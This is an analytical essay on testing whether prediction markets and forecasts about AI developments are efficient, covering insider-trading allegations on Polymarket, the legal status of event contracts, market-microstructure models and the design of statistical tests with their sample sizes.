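According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, looked up confidential company data and risked $2,754,092 on related Polymarket markets between 15 October and 4 December 2025. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, but these remain allegations. The bets were on who would appear in Google's annual list of top searches, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has also sued him, alleging that he opened the rankings at least twice before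 betting on at least 23 contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026).

The strong form clearly fails for the search bets. Google said the tool was available to all employees, yet a bet on the singer d4vd, who topped the list, returned nearly 20 times the stake, which implies a price of about 5 cents.

The account's record would not have been enough to identify an insider. A profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million implies an average price of roughly 70 cents, and Gizmodo reported that 22 of the 23 bets won. If the bets were independent and each had a 70% chance, a bettor would do that well by luck about 0.3% of the time. If all of Polymarket's accounts placed such bets, thousands could match the record. The case depends on records that outside testers don't have. Jacobs's *Google engineer arrested for using internal search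 data* describes how investigators traced the money to a cryptocurrency account opened with Spagnuolo's Italian identity card.

The bet on the launch day of Gemini 3.0, which Gizmodo also reported, was closer to an ordinary AI contract. It was less lopsided than the search bets, so it is weaker evidence of inside knowledge. Jacobs notes that some of the money that left the account seems to have come from other profitable trades, which prosecutors have not specified.

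Wired reported in late February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. An executive had told staff about the dismissal earlier in the year. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether any were among the 77 positions that Unusual Whales flagged.

The bets on GPT-5.2 are harder to interpret. The Information found that a handful of accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, and that four of them profited when GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Without a count of the accounts that lost, we can't rule out that the four winners had read the same rumour.

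### Whether the bets were illegal

The commodities charges depend partly on whether an event contract is a "swap", a type of financial contract that federal law regulates. Spagnuolo's lawyers say his bets were ordinary gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They also argue that the US has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who bet on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

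Van Dyke made a similar argument about swaps. On 26 October the judge refused to dismiss the charges and left the swaps question for trial, according to The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). She ruled that commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information, and that confidential military information can count as property under the wire fraud law. The wire fraud charge could therefore survive even if the contracts are not swaps. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that Van Dyke plans to argue that military personnel did not widely regard such trading as illegal.

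Two weeks later, another judge in the same district ruled against Novig, a sports prediction market that wanted to block New York's gambling laws. She found that its sports contracts were not swaps because they did not depend on events with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence, according to The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026). The ruling was preliminary and came in a civil case. Its reasoning would help Spagnuolo, since a singer's search ranking has little obvious economic effect. It would help much less if someone had bet on the release date of a leading AI model, which can move share prices.

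### Do insiders improve the price?

Supporters of insider betting argue that it makes secret information public. If employees buy before a launch, for example, the price rises and other people learn that a launch is more likely. Evidence that a small minority of accounts makes most of the price corrections supports the value of informed traders. But Gómez-Cram and colleagues' 1,950 candidates for trading on non-public information are equal to less than 4% of the number of accounts in that minority, so most informed traders apparently don't need secrets.

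The opposing argument is that other people stop trading when they expect to lose to insiders. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in 1985. In a simple version, a contract has a 50% chance of paying, a share m of arriving traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Buyers include everyone who knows that the answer is Yes, so a market maker who wants to break even must ask for (1 + m) / 2, the chance of Yes given that someone wants to buy. The matching bid is (1 − m) / 2.

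| Share of insiders | Bid | Ask | Ordinary trader's expected loss per contract | Trades until the price reaches about 90 cents, if the answer is Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 cents | 51 cents | 1 cent | 2,700 |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents | 110 |
| 30% | 35 cents | 65 cents | 15 cents | 12 |

More insiders make the price converge on the truth much faster, but ordinary traders lose more money. With 10 insiders among 100 traders, each insider gains 45 cents at the opening prices and each of the other 90 loses 5 cents on average. If 60 of those 90 leave, insiders make up a quarter of the remaining traders and the expected loss rises to 12.5 cents, which drives out more ordinary traders. Once only insiders are left, no market maker will sell Yes for less than $1 and trading stops.

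Wider bid-ask spreads on release-date contracts than on leaderboard contracts of similar price and volume would suggest that market makers fear trading against insiders. Uncertainty about the release-date contracts' rules could also widen their spreads.

For forecasting AI, insider trading probably does more harm than good. The insiders in the Iran case began buying hours before the news, and Unusual Whales' browser example covers 40 hours. Such trades give the public little extra warning, while fear of insiders can discourage people from trading weeks earlier, when a good forecast would be more useful. *ForesightFlow* argues instead that informed trades matter most when people rely on the price to coordinate.

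Insiders can also influence the outcome. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) mentions a French investigation into whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win weather bets. A manager able to delay a model's release by a day could change the outcome of a bet on the release date without tampering with any measurement.

### Forecasts collected inside organisations

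An organisation can collect its staff's credences without letting them take money from outsiders. Google did this with Prophit, an internal market it opened in 2005. Employees traded with play money that they could exchange for prize-draw tickets, and nearly 1,500 of them made at least one trade in its early years.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied this market, along with others at Ford and an unnamed materials company, in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). Prices were fairly efficient even though traders were few and prizes small. Across the three companies, the markets' mean squared error was up to 25% lower than the companies' own experts', which makes the typical error up to about 13% smaller.

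The most notable bias in Prophit, Google's internal market, was optimism. An earlier study of the market, co-written by Justin Wolfers, found that this optimism was stronger after days when Google's share price had risen. Experienced and successful traders bet against the bias, which shrank over time. The market has since closed.

Optimism matters for AI companies because many of their internal questions are about whether a project will finish on time. If staff give launches a 90% chance of meeting their deadlines but only 70% do, outsiders who bet on the 90% figure would lose money at any price above 70 cents.

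In one informal poll that has become public, METR's staff gave a 68% chance that the 50% time horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026. That is fairly close to the roughly 75% chance that Ajeya Cotra's January forecast implies.

METR's staff have unusually good information because they test some models before release. They also choose the tasks and publish the estimates, so anyone who bet against them on METR's results would be in much the same position as the people who bet against AlphaRaccoon. One poll is not enough to show whether they use that information well. The poll's Brier score will be 0.10 if the horizon passes 16 hours and 0.46 if it does not.

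OpenAI's forecasts from simulated ChatGPT conversations are closer to a testable internal record, although they reflect the output of a procedure rather than its staff's credences.

A lab could test the strong form on its own launches without revealing its plans. Before each launch, it would record the staff's pooled probability that the model will come out by a stated date, and publish a cryptographic hash of the record (a code that hides the number but would expose any later change to it). After the date passed, it would publish the number. The encompassing test would then show whether the staff's forecasts predicted errors in the public prices from when the forecasts were recorded.

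Suppose that staff give each of 40 model launches a 90% chance of being on time, the public price is always 60 cents, and 34 models launch on time. The best weighted average of the two forecasts then puts a weight of 0.83 on the staff's, because the price was 25 points too low and the staff were 5 points too high. That would be strong evidence that the price lacked information held inside the company, and obtaining it wouldn't require identifying an insider.

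## Deciding what counts as a violation of efficiency

A pattern in prices, such as contracts that pay out more often than their prices imply, does not by itself show that traders ignored information. A tester also needs to know what an efficient price would have been, which depends on how traders value money and risk, and she needs enough unrelated events to rule out luck.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

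Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, wrote that "market efficiency per se is not testable". Testing whether a price properly reflects information requires a model of what the price should be. When a price fails the test, either traders ignored the information or the model is wrong, an ambiguity known as the joint-hypothesis problem.

*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the usual model of a prediction market, in which the price equals the probability, holds only under strong assumptions, and no real AI contract meets them all.

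Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system makes some major scientific breakthrough this year. It costs 20 cents, and the true chance is 25%. There are at least two ways to explain the low price:

- Traders underestimate AI. Their average credence is 20%, and the price matches it.
- Traders know that the chance is 25%, but they expect the breakthrough to make them a third richer. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar would then be worth 0.75 times as much to them if it happened. That lowers the odds from 0.333 to 0.25, which is a price of 20 cents.

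In both cases, a quarter of such contracts pay out and a buyer gains 5 cents on average, so the tester could not determine which explanation is right even from thousands of settled contracts.

She can still put a limit on how much of the gap a risk premium explains. If a breakthrough would plausibly make traders only 10% richer, the price should be 23.3 cents, so the premium accounts for 1.7 cents of the 5-cent gap. She can also look at contracts whose outcomes hardly affect anyone's wealth, such as which company leads the Arena leaderboard. If the same gap appears there, a risk premium is an unlikely cause.

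Short windows also help separate efficiency from the question of what prices should be. Fama considered event studies the most direct evidence on efficiency because they come closest to doing this. If the 5-cent gap closed evenly over a year, it would move the price by about 0.014 cents a day, which is tiny next to the effect of the release of a new AI model.

### Why some error has to remain

Even with the right model, a tester should expect to find some error. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market cannot be perfectly efficient when gathering information is costly. If prices already contained all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so. Prices would then contain no costly information, and someone could profit by gathering it.

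In their model, a trader can pay a cost c to learn part of what determines an asset's return. Traders who pay move the price, and everyone else tries to learn from it. The others can't learn everything, because the price also moves for reasons unrelated to information. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. The number of informed traders settles where paying is no better than not paying. At that point,

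Var(return | price) / Var(return | information) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, someone who sees only the price faces about 10.5% more variance than someone who paid. The ratio is 1, meaning perfect efficiency, only if information is free or traders don't mind risk at all. Surprisingly, more noise does not change the ratio, because it attracts more informed traders. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove their results only for one convenient kind of utility and for normally distributed returns, but the basic argument doesn't depend on either.

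On small exchanges, the remaining error can be large. Bürgi and colleagues show the offers on a Kalshi inflation contract six days before the figure came out, when traders could buy $33.60 of Yes at 32 cents and another $3,336 at 33 cents. If the true chance was 37%, someone who bought all of it would expect to make about $250 after fees. A trader who had to spend more than $250 on research to find the error would expect to lose money by correcting it.

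Fama therefore calls Michael Jensen's weaker definition more economically sensible. Under this definition, prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on more of it would not cover the cost.

### The standard for a priced contract

Profit is also the easiest part of efficiency to test. In university lecture slides, Franzoni (2026) calls the idea that prices "fully reflect" information suggestive but empirically useless. Researchers can instead test whether anyone makes abnormal profits by trading on the information. One approach is to examine professional traders' profits, but outsiders can't see what information they used, and a professional who earns no abnormal profit may lack skill. The same goes for the AI models that lost money on Kalshi.

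A better approach is to test a trading rule. The rule violates efficiency if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The tester fixed it before seeing the outcomes.
2. It uses only information that traders had at the time.
3. It earns a profit after fees, the bid-ask spread and the cost of capital.
4. It does so across independent events.
5. No plausible risk premium explains the profit.

The third condition removes many apparent violations. Suppose contracts with a midpoint of 50 cents pay out 55% of the time. A buyer pays the ask of 51 cents, a fee of 1.25 cents at Polymarket's Tech rate, and about 0.3 cents in lost interest if the contract settles in two months. These costs cut her expected profit from 5 cents to about 2.4 cents per contract.

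Interest matters more for contracts on distant AI events, because it can pull their prices towards 50 cents even if no trader is mistaken. Estimates of this effect vary widely. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites earlier work that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on the exchange Intrade, and a model that implies about 6 points. Maresca then had language models trade contracts with known true probabilities. Lengthening the contracts from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of bias, and paying interest on positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Language models may be more rational than human traders, so the effect among humans could be larger. A 5-point error in two-year AI contracts is therefore weak evidence of inefficiency unless it also appears in contracts that settle within weeks.

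The last condition requires a judgment about risk. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that makers' 2.6% gain on higher-priced Kalshi contracts may be no more than fair compensation for risk. They cite Paul Samuelson's argument that someone who rejects one such bet should also reject a series of them, in response to the objection that makers could reduce their risk by spreading money over many contracts.

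That argument applies only to someone who would reject the single bet. A trader with logarithmic utility and $10,000 who stakes $100 expects to gain $2.60 with a standard deviation of $33, and she would give up only about 5 cents to avoid that risk. She would have to stake nearly half her wealth on one contract before the risk cancelled the gain. A risk premium is a better explanation for contracts that would all lose together, such as bets against an AI breakthrough.

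Bürgi and colleagues also suggest that traders may not have known about the bias before researchers published it. A tester can allow for this by estimating a trading rule on one year's contracts and applying it to the next year's.

### The standard for a credence

A stated credence involves no fees or interest, so the standard is simpler. A forecaster violates efficiency if a rule, fixed in advance and using only what she knew when she stated her credence, predicts her errors or later revisions.

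A version of the joint-hypothesis problem remains, because the tester must assume that the stated number is the forecaster's credence. Staff who give a launch a 90% chance may believe the chance is 70% but not want to annoy their manager. Forecasters may also have answered a slightly different question, as the respondents may have done if they read annualised revenue as revenue for the whole year.

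The difficulty of getting information is a weaker excuse for an inefficient forecast from an AI system than for one from a market. If a system forecasts an 80% chance of success when a log in its prompt shows a 55% success rate on similar tasks, it could have used the log with almost no extra computation. If the log wasn't in the prompt, the system didn't have the information, and the failure belongs to the organisation, which had the log and used the 80% figure without correcting it.

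A violation can also be certain but too small to matter much. Correcting a constant bias of d lowers the expected Brier score by d². Removing the 25-point bias in this example lowers the score by 0.0625, while removing a 5-point bias lowers it by only 0.0025.

### How many questions a test needs

A tester has to choose how often she will accept a false alarm and how often she wants to detect a real bias. The usual choices are 5%, the significance level, and 80%, the power. If the price is p and the bias is d, she needs about

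n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent questions.

| Bias at a price of 50 cents | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 784 |
| 10 points | 196 |
| 20 points | 49 |

Detecting the profit takes more questions than detecting the bias. It would take about 3,400 questions to detect the 2.4 cents that remained after costs in the example. Contracts near 50 cents are also scarce. In the Kalshi data, 2.7% of prices were between 50 and 59 cents, and about two thirds were either at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

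The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, which AI questions seldom are. If N questions fall into groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With 200 questions in 10 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the evidence is worth about 30 questions. The tester could then reliably detect only a bias of about 26 points.

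Adding questions to the same ten groups would barely help. Even thousands of questions would be worth no more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33, independent ones. Spreading the 200 questions over 40 groups of five would make them worth about 91.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports standard errors roughly 50 times as large when it accounts for dependence between Kalshi trades as when it treats every trade as independent. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the trades carry about 1/2,500 as much information as the same number of independent trades would. The study also found that large political trades were worse calibrated than single-contract ones, with a 95% interval for the gap in slopes of 0.29 to 0.75 when it treated trades as independent and 0.12 to 1.80 when it used whole events as the unit.

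By the same reasoning, one surprising year of AI progress is close to one observation. If the errors on six benchmark and revenue forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only 1.2 independent questions, so the mostly low forecasts in the 2025 survey are little evidence of a lasting bias. If each year counts as one observation and efficient forecasts are equally likely to be too low or too high, rejecting efficiency at the 5% level would take six years of errors in the same direction. An annual survey that began with 2025 could not do that before the end of 2030.

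Finance researchers have been misled by single episodes before. Fama recalls that he and Kenneth French found, in data from 1926 to 1985, that high stock returns over three to five years tended to be followed by low ones. When they left out 1926 to 1940, the evidence for a strong pattern disappeared.

### Findings and their innocent explanations

The table lists the findings a tester of AI forecasts is most likely to see. The last column gives the form of efficiency each finding would violate if it passed the further test.

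| Finding | Innocent explanation | Further test | Form violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large miss, such as an 8-cent contract that pays | Unlikely events sometimes happen | Collect every contract at that price and count how many paid | None from one miss; semi-strong if public information predicted which ones paid |
| Errors in one direction, such as forecasts of AI scores that are mostly too low | One fast year raised all the scores | Repeat over several years and on unrelated subjects | Semi-strong, since past errors are public |
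| A median arrival date that keeps moving later | Time passing without an arrival moves a rational median later | Take the probability of arrival by a fixed date, and check on many questions whether past revisions predict the next | Weak |
| Cheap contracts that lose money | Fees, interest, or one event with many losing contracts | Count each event once and check whether the opposite bet makes money after costs | Weak, since the price alone predicts the loss |
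| A slow reaction to a new model | People learned slowly how good it was, or the last recorded trade was old | Start timing when the leaderboard publishes its score, and use bids and asks | Semi-strong |
| An insider's profit | Luck among many accounts, or careful reading of public sources | Pick accounts by a fixed rule, then check their later bets | Strong |
| Prices that contradict each other | Different rules, old trades, or events that tend to happen together | Compare bids and asks from the same moment, under the same rules and after costs | Weak |

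The three forms of efficiency are nested because the semi-strong form covers all public information, including past prices, and the strong form adds private information. A weak-form violation therefore also violates the other two. An insider's profit from knowing a release date violates only the strong form, and the price may still reflect everything the public knew.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of weights. With each contract counted equally, the cheap Polymarket contracts that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied lost money on average but won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This is possible because a return is the error in probability divided by the price. Suppose a 1-cent contract has a 0.5% chance of paying $1 and a 9-cent contract has a 10% chance. Their returns are −50% and +11%, which average −19%, but their errors in probability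 are −0.5 and +1 percentage points, which average +0.25. The weights can also change the result. In the weather category, cheap contracts lost about 25% when each contract counted equally but gained about 25% when each dollar counted equally. A tester who chooses the measure or the weights after seeing the results can therefore often choose the conclusion.

Fees alone don't account for the losses in their results, because cheap contracts still lost 5.2% in markets without a reported fee, with each contract counted equally.

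Prices for related events can look contradictory when they are consistent. Suppose a contract on OpenAI leading Arena costs 40 cents and one on OpenAI leading LiveBench costs 50. A parlay, which pays only if both happen, should cost 20 cents if the events are independent. But the same strong model could lead both, so only a parlay price above 40 cents would contradict the other two.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that Kalshi's parlays across different sports games cost more than the product of the separate prices. Different games are close to independent, so correlation is a less plausible explanation for the gap. Some of the gap could still come from errors in the separate prices. If two favourites each cost 80 cents but win 82% of the time, the product of their prices is 64 cents, but the parlay is worth about 67 cents.

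### A plan for testing AI contracts

The most practical main test is whether prices react slowly to new models. It needs far fewer events than a test of settled outcomes, because a price typically moves only a few cents in a day, while a 50-cent contract settles 50 cents away from its price. Interest and risk premiums also have little effect on the result.

1. **Sample.** Before the test starts, the tester publishes a list of AI companies, a definition of a flagship release and the code she will use. For each later release, she takes the contract on whether that company will lead Arena at the end of the month. Releases within two days of each other count as one event.

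2. **Exclusions.** She skips a contract if, when she would trade, its price is outside 10 to 90 cents, its bid-ask spread is over 5 cents or fewer than 500 contracts are on offer. Bürgi and colleagues dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of total volume by the close or a final spread above 20 cents. That is reasonable for describing prices, but a trader could not have applied those filters in advance.

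3. **Main test.** If the midpoint has moved by at least 5 cents an hour after the announcement, she buys in the same direction at the ask. She sells at the bid 24 hours after the announcement and averages the profit per event after both fees. Using later trade prices instead could make the rule look better than it is. Among the cheap contracts that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could follow throughout, purchases through posted offers were up 6.6% a day later at trade prices but down 36.3% at settlement.

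4. **Sample size.** At a price near 50 cents with a 2-cent spread, trading costs about 4.5 cents, so the price has to drift by 6.5 cents on average to leave a profit of 2. If the later price changes vary by about 5 cents, she needs 49 events to detect that profit, or 22 to detect a profit of 3 cents. Four leading labs made only 30 major releases in the three years to December 2025, so she should include more companies.

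5. **Many tests.** The main test keeps the 5% threshold because she named it in advance. She might also test cheap contracts, gaps between prices and expert panels, and contradictions between deadlines. With three such tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% if they are independent. Holm's correction prevents this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 1.67%, the next below 2.5% and the last below 5%, stopping at the first failure. Fama warned that dredging through data can make returns look predictable by chance, and a tester who tries three averages, two price bands and four dates has already run 24 versions of one test.

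6. **Result.** An average profit of 2 cents over 49 events would have a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 cents. If the same rule also made a profit on the next year's releases, and enough contracts were on offer to cover the cost of running it, that would count as a violation of semi-strong efficiency. An average profit of zero with the same interval width would rule out profits above about 1.4 cents per contract from this rule.
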